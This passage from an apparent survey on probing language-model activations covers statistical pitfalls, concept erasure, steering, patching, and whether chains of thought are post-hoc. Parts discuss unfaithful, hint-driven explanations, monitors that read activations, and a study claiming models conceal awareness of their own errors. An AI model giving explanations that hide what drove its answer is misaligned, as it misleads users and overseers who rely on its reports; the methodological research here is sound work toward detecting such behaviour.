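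Mehrafarin and Konstas's detection experiment also shows how to test a probe. They took activations from a model's chain of thought and copied each one into a run of the same question in which the model had to answer at once. They labeled each activation by whether that run then gave the correct answer. They divided the questions into five groups, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and rotated the groups. Splitting the activations at random would have put near-copies of training examples into the test set, because activations from the same text are very similar. Over 25 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On multi-step arithmetic, the Llama probe reached 0.88, although the model almost never solved those problems without reasoning.

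### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible enough classifier with enough training data can learn a task from any input that preserves the relevant facts. A high score might then reflect the classifier's learning and be only weak evidence of how the model organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They used ELMo, an early language model, and probes that predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories.

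For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A random assignment follows no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn it only by memorising words one at a time. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
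| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large network also learned 92.8% of an arbitrary assignment, so its extra 0.1 points over the linear probe aren't evidence that it found more grammar in the activations. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the usual way to restrain probes, didn't improve selectivity, but shrinking the network did, while barely reducing accuracy. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity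 was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets a single category in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probing method scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. That would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. Activations contain the identity of the word, so a probe that reads it easily will do well on the control, which assumes that activations contain nothing useful for the random task. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed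 to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure accounts for how hard the labels are to extract and requires less tuning of the probe.

Researchers who probe explanations can't simply copy Hewitt and Liang's control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as assigning random labels to inputs. The control works for words because words from the training set appear again in the test set. If every test example is new, no probe can predict its random label, so control accuracy stays at chance however much the probe has memorised. For explanations, the closest equivalent of a recurring word is a recurring question. Splitting the data by question, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, prevents training questions from recurring in the test set.

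### Cues that are already in the text

A model computes its activations from text, so a probe can succeed by detecting something any reader could see in that text. For example, Macar and colleagues found that the word "Wait" appears less often in hinted reasoning. A probe trained to detect hint use might learn little more than this difference in word frequency, which a word counter could measure with less computation.

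The remedy is to train a classifier on the text alone and see how much the probe improves on it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists sensible features for classifying single reasoning steps, including the step's position and length, the count of numbers and arithmetic symbols, and the similarity of its wording to earlier steps and to the question. If the label could depend on how hard the question is, the comparison also needs a classifier trained only on the question.

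*Two Regimes* includes baselines of both kinds for its hint-induced texts. The scores are AUROCs.

| What the classifier receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Surface features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| The text, through a separate language encoder | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| The question only | 0.646 | 0.664 |

The probes beat the best alternative by 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. A reader who saw only the first row would attribute a much larger advantage to the activations. The question-only scores are above chance because the hint-induced texts came from questions the model had failed, while the other texts came from questions it had solved.

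The experimenters removed the hint before running the stored texts through the model again to collect activations, so everything the probe used had to come from the question and the written reasoning. The remaining margin therefore shows that the model's activations summarized that text better than the baselines did, not that the probe detected hidden traces of the hint. A stronger text classifier might close the gap.

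The choice of baseline matters in other studies too. Before evaluating their probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a probe had to beat the best classifier without access to activations by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information from inside the model. Their probe for whether the final answer was correct reached 0.81 with both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or reversed its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The difference was statistically reliable but below the 0.05 threshold. A simpler classifier with the same eleven features did worse, so using it as the baseline would have exaggerated the probe's advantage.

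They had even less success at finding the step where an attempt went irrecoverably wrong. These steps tend to come late, so a rule that predicted a late step from the text's length alone was hard to beat. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat that rule in any of ten runs.

The model's own output probabilities provide another easy-to-compute baseline for a probe. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model would be sensitive to a shortcut in physics problems. It reached an AUROC of 0.76, well above the 0.60 of a classifier that read the chain of thought. But a score based on entropy, which measures how spread out the model's output probabilities are, reached 0.73, and the sample of 135 problem families was too small to distinguish the probe's performance from the entropy score's.

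Some probes do overcome these problems. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The Llama probes correctly identified the capability that the wording was meant to disguise 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text classifiers. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a more mixed result for probes that predict a model's decision whether to intervene. Before the model's reasoning, the probes did only slightly better than a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt, and afterwards they did much better. The early predictions were therefore poor evidence that the model had already decided, because the prompt's wording alone was enough to predict the decision nearly as well.

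### Picking the best layer afterwards

In a model with 32 layers, researchers can train a probe on each layer, and they often report the best one. If each layer had a 5% chance of producing an impressive score by luck, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the true figure is lower, but finding out how much lower requires testing.

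A permutation test estimates what luck can do by destroying any real relation between activations and labels. To allow for the choice of layer, the version in *Two Regimes* repeats that choice every time:

1. Train a probe at every layer and record the highest AUROC, T.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, train again at every layer with the same shuffled labels, and record the highest AUROC again.
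3. Repeat the shuffle B times.

In symbols,

T = maximum over layers of AUROC

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose T is at least the observed T) / (B + 1)

If 37 out of 200 shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, p = 38/201, or 0.19. A probe of Llama 3.1 8B got exactly this p-value when the experimenters trained it to separate faithful from unfaithful explanations of correct answers in FaithCoT-Bench. Its AUROC at the best layer was 0.759, which looks respectable. But only 26 of the 163 explanations were unfaithful, and with so few examples the best of many layers will often look good by chance. The corresponding Qwen probe had a lower AUROC, 0.701, and passed with p = 0.014. It had 48 unfaithful examples out of 200. (The test also processed the activations more cautiously than the headline analysis did. This lowered the Llama figure to 0.679 and left the Qwen figure unchanged.)

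Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing the layer without looking at the test examples. In nested cross-validation, they set aside some examples, choose the layer with the rest, and then score the probe on the ones they set aside. For explanations of wrong answers, this lowered the Llama probe's AUROC from 0.709 to 0.67 and the Qwen probe's from 0.616 to 0.55. *Why2Speak* uses the same procedure for all its probes. Subhnil and colleagues chose their layers by how well a probe predicted whether the final answer was correct, and then used those layers to study types of failure, so the choice couldn't favour the result they cared about.

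A low p-value only shows that a probe's result is unlikely to be due to chance. A probe that has learned to detect long texts, or texts about chemistry, will easily pass a significance test if length or subject correlates with the label.

### When one label is much more common

Accuracy is a poor measure when the classes differ greatly in size. Suppose a hint determined the answer in 100 of 1,000 explanations and played no part in the other 900. A classifier that always says "no hint" is right 90% of the time but detects none of the hint cases. A probe that catches 60 of the 100 hint cases and raises 90 false alarms is right 87% of the time, so it scores lower despite detecting most of the hint cases.

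One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two classes. It is (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75% for the probe and (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50% for the constant classifier, whose AUROC is also 0.5. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed such a measure because on average only 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's had the positive label. They also balanced the classes in the training data, since a probe trained on very unequal classes can reach a low error by nearly always predicting the common one.

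Neither measure makes up for a shortage of examples. With 26 unfaithful explanations, as in the Llama probe above, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 1/26, or almost 0.04.

### Testing outside the training distribution

Questions that were absent from training may still share the training questions' subject, format and source, and a probe can rely on regularities that hold only for questions of that kind. In a leave-one-domain-out test, the researcher trains on all the domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. On FaithCoT-Bench, the Llama probe for explanations of wrong answers scored between 0.60 and 0.71 on domains it hadn't trained on, close to its 0.67 on familiar ones. These scores are modest, but they don't seem to depend on one subject.

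The probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained lost more when tested on other tasks. For Llama, the average AUROC fell from 0.84 on new questions from the same task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same type, such as another logic task, and to 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Probes trained on arithmetic scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types. Almost all the transfer scores were still better than chance, so the probes had learned something general, but reporting only the 0.84 would overstate how much.

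### A perfect score that shows very little

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built a probe that appeared flawless, then looked for other explanations of its success. Some researchers believe that language models represent different types of reasoning differently. Philosophers traditionally distinguish deduction, which applies rules, from induction, which generalises from cases, and abduction, which looks for the best explanation. Sahoo and colleagues took 250 questions for each type from a different benchmark, using LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. In αNLI, a model chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

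They gave all 750 questions to Qwen3-14B and recorded its activations at the last token of the input. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation (permutation test, p < 0.0002). The activations for the three types formed clearly separate clusters.

But every deductive question came from LogiQA and every inductive one from ARC. A probe that recognised the benchmark would be right every time without detecting anything about reasoning, and a probe trained to name the benchmark also scored 100%. To control for format, Sahoo and colleagues described each question by its source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They used a regression to predict the activation from this description and kept only what the regression could not predict:

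residual = h − (h as predicted from source, number of options and length)

A new probe, trained on the residuals, identified the type of reasoning 33.5% of the time. Guessing among three types gives 33.3%.

They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation, but the fall to chance doesn't establish that, because the description includes the source, and in this design the source and the type of reasoning are the same variable. A regression given the source predicts roughly the average activation for each benchmark. If those averages were 2, 5 and 9, subtracting them would leave every group with an average of zero. A linear probe would then have almost no linear signal for telling the groups apart, even if the model represented the three types of reasoning separately.

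Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work a gentler version that removes only the number of options and the length. One of their other checks suggests that such a version would leave much of the separation in place. When they compared only the two benchmarks with four options per question, the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options cannot be the main explanation. Vocabulary and subject matter could be, and so could reasoning. (They also report 33.3% for a classifier that sees only the number of options. That is surprisingly low, because αNLI is the only benchmark with two options, and this fact alone should allow 67%.)

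In one further experiment, the model's written reasoning resembled the intended type in 42.5% of cases, only slightly above chance. In another, steering the activations from one type towards another had no more effect than pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286, with at most 15 questions). These results are weak evidence against separate modes of reasoning. The original 100% result is still not evidence for them, because the design cannot distinguish a type of reasoning from a benchmark.

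If each label comes from a different source, no statistical correction can separate the effect of the label from that of the source. Each source has to contain examples with both labels, ideally for the same questions. A probe for unfaithfulness may likewise detect the source instead of unfaithfulness if its faithful and unfaithful examples come from different sources. The hint-induced texts in *Two Regimes* have a milder version of this problem, because the two groups came from the same datasets but from questions of different difficulty.

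### Readouts that need no labels

A probe can answer only the question its label defines. Researchers at Anthropic have developed a more general readout, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the average of

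‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

as small as possible, where the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two vectors. Nobody has to label anything or decide in advance what to look for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

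The output, however, is itself an explanation that may be false. The texts sometimes contain invented details of the input, and The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* puts the accuracy of their claims about the input at about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotations or numbers. Claims about what the model was internally considering may be wrong just as often, and they are much harder to verify because they can't be checked against the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading the texts for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. It also warns that producing hundreds of tokens for each activation takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring, whereas a linear probe needs only one weighted sum.

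The training objective helps to explain the errors, because a text can be good enough to reconstruct an activation even if some of its claims are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by scoring true accounts of an activation against other accounts. The true account scored better than accounts of different activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored better than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. More training doesn't reliably fix the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran several tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, including one that checked whether the texts reveal that a hint misled the model. Performance on all the tests improved early in training, but on some it later declined.

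## Whether the model uses the information a probe finds

Even a probe that passes every check on chance, text cues and training data doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In the planet example, a probe might correctly predict from a model's activations that the prompt contained a professor's hint, even if the hint had no effect on the model's answer. To find out whether the information affects the answer, researchers have to change the activations and measure how the answer changes.

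### Information that serves no purpose

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks learned from ordinary sentence pairs, while others learned only from pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. They then used a probe to identify the tense of new sentences from each network's activations. For one typical design, the probe was right 82.9% of the time with ordinary training and 82.8% with past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing.

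Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started them from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but the two groups still scored almost the same. The probe therefore found tense about equally in both groups, although the networks had never needed it for their task.

A network trained only on the past tense might still react to a present-tense verb, so this doesn't quite prove that tense had no effect on its answers. A second experiment comes closer to ruling out such an effect. The networks had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b, and the experimenters inserted a c at a random later position in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer and appeared throughout training, so a network that relied on it would have made more mistakes. A probe could still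 detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that larger ones have the capacity to keep information they don't need.

### Erasing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it from the activations should change the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. Their method has four steps:

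1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations in the last layer.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Have the model predict words from the altered activations and compare its accuracy with the original.

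The second step is a projection. If w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (w·h) w

For example, if h is (5, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w·h is 3 and the new activation h′ is (3.2, −2.4). The probe's score for h′ is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, so the score no longer carries any information about h.

Removing any direction loses some information, and that alone could lower accuracy. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

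| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

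The probe identified both phrase starts and parts of speech far more accurately than chance. Erasing parts of speech lowered the model's accuracy by about 32 percentage points, compared with fewer than 5 for erasing random directions, while erasing phrase starts did not lower it. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the drop that erasure caused (a rank correlation of 0.085), though six properties is a small sample. The last row shows why the random-direction control matters. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Removing that many ruins the predictions whichever dimensions they are, so the drop to 7.1% is weak evidence that grammatical relations matter.

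The result for phrase starts also has limits. The experimenters erased the property only from the last layer, and they suggest that the model may have finished using it by then. The word the model had to predict was also visible in the input, which made the task easy. When they hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% with nothing erased, 56.9% after they erased phrase starts, and 57.5% after they removed random directions instead. The property may therefore help a little when the task is harder.

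### When erasure damages something else

Erasing what a probe detects is the same as erasing the property only if the probe detects nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that probes rarely meet this condition. Earlier work, including a 2022 review by Belinkov, had pointed out that a probe will use correlated features if they improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a probe can use them even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. If a correlated feature helps separate those examples, using it widens the margin, so the probe gives it some weight.

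In one illustration, the activations contain one number for a person's profession and one for their gender, and a classifier predicts profession using only the first. If gender and profession are correlated in the training data, a gender probe will also give some weight to the profession number. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes the two numbers, so the classifier starts to respond to gender, which it had ignored before.

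They tested this on classifiers trained with the property held constant, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. Erasing the property should therefore not have affected accuracy. In one task, the classifiers judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". The repeated projection preserved accuracy when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated, but reduced it to guessing at every level of correlation between them. In those correlated cases, amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifiers had used negation.

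Comparing with random directions does not solve this problem. The probe's directions point partly towards the correlated features, while random directions damage those features only by accident, so the damage from erasing the property would still look larger. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained its final step. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing grammatical relations had also removed something else. But full recovery doesn't prove that the erasure was precise, because a retrained model can use the restored property to replace a correlated feature it lost.

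*LEACE* (2023) offers a method of exact linear erasure that avoids training a probe. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction, by any of the usual (convex) measures of error, if and only if every group has the same average activation. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two groups, the formula reduces to

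h′ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

where d is the difference between the groups' averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together.

The invented example with two numbers per activation shows how repeated projection differs from LEACE. The hint-driven runs had activations (5, 4) and (1, 0), the others had (4, 4) and (0, 0), and a probe with weights 1 and −1 separated them perfectly. Projecting out that probe's direction gives (4.5, 4.5) and (0.5, 0.5) for the hint-driven runs and leaves the others unchanged. The groups' averages still differ, so a second projection is needed. It turns all four activations into (0, 0), which erases the second number even though that number never distinguished the groups on its own. LEACE instead turns each group's activations into (4.5, 4) and (0.5, 0), which makes the groups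 identical and keeps the second number intact.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are not linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score's AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose one group has the scores 3, −1, −1 and −1 and the other has four scores of 0. Both average 0, but the AUROC is 0.25, or 0.75 with the signs reversed.

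*LEACE* also doesn't fully answer the objection by Kumar and colleagues. If the hint-driven runs involve harder questions, the groups' averages will differ partly because of difficulty, and equalising the averages will erase some information about difficulty too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a related method, SPLINCE, that erases the property while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label for the main task. This protects some useful information, but the researcher has to decide in advance what to protect. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the property, which is the most direct way to measure how often the method wrongly indicates that a classifier uses it.

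### Steering and patching

Steering adds a direction to the activations during a run:

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength of the push. If a researcher steers the model towards "hint-driven" and it chooses the hinted option more often, and steering the other way has the opposite effect, then the direction influences the answer. But a large enough push in any direction can change an answer by making the activation unlike anything the model normally computes. The usual control is to add random directions of equal size. Sahoo and colleagues' attempt to steer between types of reasoning failed this comparison.

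Random directions are a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction that affects the model's output, so a steering direction can have a larger effect than a random one without representing the property being tested. A direction from a probe trained on an unrelated property or on shuffled labels is a stricter control.

Researchers can also miss a real effect by steering in the wrong direction. In the two-number example, adding the difference between the averages, (1, 0), turns (4, 4) into (5, 4), which is a real hint-driven activation. Moving along the probe's weights instead gives (4.5, 3.5). The probe gives both the same score, but the second activation belongs to neither group. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured this mismatch in 150 real probes by comparing each probe's weights with a vector almost identical to the difference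 between the averages. The median cosine similarity was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also varied more than that vector when they retrained the probe on different questions.

In activation patching, the researcher saves an activation from a run on one prompt and inserts it at the same layer in a run on another prompt. Suppose the model answers Mars with the professor's hint and Jupiter without it. If copying one activation from the unhinted run into the hinted run changes the answer to Jupiter, that activation is enough to cancel the hint's effect. To check that the insertion itself didn't cause the change, the researcher can copy an activation from another hinted run, which should leave the answer at Mars.

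An advantage of patching over steering is that the model computed the inserted activation itself, although in a different context. But patching transfers everything the activation contains, so it can show that something at that layer and position affects the answer without showing that the property the probe detects is responsible.

### An error signal that does not fix errors

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's solution to a MATH problem was wrong. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the AUROC on 200 new problems was 0.95 at the end of the reasoning. In a separate analysis, it was 0.79 after the first step. The model's average stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87).

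They concluded that models detect and conceal their own errors. The evidence for concealment is that a classifier using the words of the first step scored only 0.59. This is a weak baseline, since Subhnil and colleagues' eleven text features scored within 0.04 of their correctness probe, though that comparison used complete solutions by other models.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers in four ways:

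- **Steering.** They subtracted α times the part of each activation that lay along the probe's weights. At α = 1 this is the projection used in amnesic probing, and larger values reverse the signal. The 3B model's accuracy was 53% without steering, at most 56% with it, and 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8.
- **Selection.** They had the 3B model solve each problem 12 times and picked the solution with the lowest error score. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. For 88% of the problems, at least one solution was correct.
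- **Self-correction.** Having the model redo every solution lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. Redoing only those known to be wrong raised it by 1.
- **Patching.** They blended activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. With equal parts of each, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0%, because the output became incoherent.

They describe the signal as diagnostic and not causal, meaning it indicates whether the reasoning has gone wrong but doesn't influence it. The four experiments support this less strongly than their number suggests, because selection and self-correction never alter the signal and so can't test whether it has effects. The selection result does cast doubt on what the probe detects. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 should be able to pick a good solution out of 12, unless it mainly distinguishes hard problems from easy ones. For the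 3B model, the average error scores of correct and wrong solutions to the same problem differed by 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed.

The patching result shows that blending two solutions disrupts the model, which provides little evidence about the error signal in particular. Steering is the most relevant test, but it measures the wrong outcome. If the model uses the signal to decide when to check its work, for example, removing the signal would make it check less often, and its accuracy might fall or stay the same. Measuring how often the model rechecks a step or expresses doubt would be a better test. The experimenters also steered along the probe's weights, which may point well away from the difference between wrong and correct solutions.

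In the patching experiment, however, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The percentages reported for that model are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would make the gain only two extra correct answers. The study is good evidence that suppressing this direction doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the model makes no use of the signal.

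### Building the intervention into the measurement

Two later studies made an intervention part of the measurement from the start. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and treat them as concepts. The standard autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features, of which around 105 are active at a time. The test has three steps:

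1. Record the activation at the point where the model gives its answer, once with the question alone and once after a chain of thought.
2. Find the features that are active in both.
3. Subtract these shared features from the activation in the run without reasoning, and let the model continue.

The score is the resulting loss of probability:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

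Suppose removing the shared features lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.25, while removing the same number of other features lowers it only to 0.79. Δp is then 0.55 for the shared features and 0.01 for the others. In five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, the effects of the controls were near zero, including one that matched the size of the change to the activation. Removing the same number of the strongest features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. Strong features may be more likely to be active in both runs, though the size-matched control is evidence that strength doesn't fully explain the shared features' effect.

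The amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of Δp. When the overlap was above the median, Δp was also above the median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Finding the same features in both runs is therefore weak evidence of how much they affect the answer, just as decoding information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Δp also varied by layer, differing by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, so testing a single layer could be misleading.

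Wang and colleagues interpret a large Δp as evidence that an explanation is faithful. But as with unlearning, the altered run contains no explanation, so a large Δp shows only that the direct answer relies on features that are also active after the reasoning. Δp was similarly high when they removed the features from the run with reasoning, but that run's input still includes the question, which could have activated the features on its own. Some of the influential features also corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning.

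The other study, from November 2026, takes its probe labels from an intervention. Mehrafarin and Konstas call an activation from a chain of thought "recovering" if copying it into a run without reasoning leads to the correct answer, and "failed" if it doesn't. Earlier activations recover the answer more often, so a probe might have succeeded by detecting the position in the text. To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes. These had an average AUROC of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for probes trained on the real labels.

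They then used the labels to change the model's answers. For each question, they took the average of the recovering activations and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. In a run without reasoning, they rotated the prompt's last activation to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length.

| Accuracy over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning | 46% | 52% |
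| With a chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to the average of the failed activations | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to one direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

The failed activations are a much stricter control than random directions. They come from the same reasoning text and layer, and for Llama their average was only about 27 degrees from the average of the recovering activations.

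The experimenters needed the correct answers to label the activations, so no one could achieve the 85% accuracy on new questions. Each direction may largely encode the answer to its own question. Directions towards different answers would then cancel out, which would explain why a direction averaged over a whole task did not help. Encoding the answer can't be the full explanation for arithmetic, where the rotated models wrote out intermediate steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama wrote 39 tokens on average, compared with 179 for a full chain of thought.

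If activations can be used to recover a correct answer, they contain information that the model can use, which is a stronger finding than that a probe can decode the information. It doesn't show that the model used this information in the run that produced the explanation. On one arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 48, the model answered −40 without reasoning and 80 after a chain of thought. It answered 48 when the experimenters rotated its activation in a direction built from that same chain of thought. The activations behind the written reasoning therefore held enough information to reach 48, even though the reasoning ended at 80.

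## Whether the answer is already fixed before the explanation

Some researchers combine probes with steering to argue that a chain of thought is post-hoc. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The final answer is decodable before the model writes any explanation.
2. The state that the probe reads causes the final answer.
3. Given that state, the explanation adds nothing.

If all three hold, the decision does not depend on the explanation. But the first two could hold without the third, because a predictable answer may still depend on the reasoning.

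### Decoding the answer before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a few facts about how items are ordered, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

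The probe was a difference-of-means direction applied to the activation at that last colon. The experimenters built it from 500 questions labelled by the model's eventual answer and tested it on another 500. They shuffled which option was A and which was B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

They also edited the reasoning in 50 correct runs for each model and task. One edit replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 minimally altered the reasoning to support the opposite answer.

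| Task | Probe AUROC, five models | Probe AUROC, Gemma 2 9B | Gemma's accuracy without and with reasoning | Gemma's answers changed by ellipsis | Gemma's answers changed by altered reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 0.999 | 87%, 88% | 2% | 70% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0.996 | 90%, 89% | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 0.956 | 78%, 89% | 52% | 54% |
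| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0.878 | 65%, 90% | 20% | 38% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. One would expect this if the models work out those answers while they write.

A high AUROC this early can still have uninteresting causes. A probe that predicts whether the final answer will be correct may simply detect easy questions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controls for this by balancing the difficulty of the sample, and reports that a signal of solution quality still appears within the first few reasoning tokens. For a probe that predicts a yes-or-no answer, wording is a bigger problem than difficulty, since hard questions can have either answer. A classifier can predict the answer from the words alone when a sentence puts an iPhone on the beaches of Iwo Jima. A text-only baseline would show how much of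 the AUROC comes from such cues.

However, the probes seem to have detected more than the right answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the AUROC rounded to 1.000 although the model's accuracy was only 87%, so the probe must have predicted most of the model's mistakes too.

A probe applied before the explanation begins cannot easily distinguish a fixed answer from a tendency. Until the model writes its first word, every run of the same question has identical activations, so the probe cannot predict which runs will end in "yes" and which in "no". If a model says "yes" in 70 runs out of 100, the probe can at best detect that tendency. An AUROC near 1 means that, at least on that task, the reasoning rarely led the model to a different answer from the one it was already likely to give. Sampling each question many times and comparing the share of "yes" answers with the probe's score would separate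 questions with a fixed answer from those with only a tendency.

### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. On questions the model had answered correctly, they steered it towards the opposite answer with increasing strength. As a control, they used random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe's.

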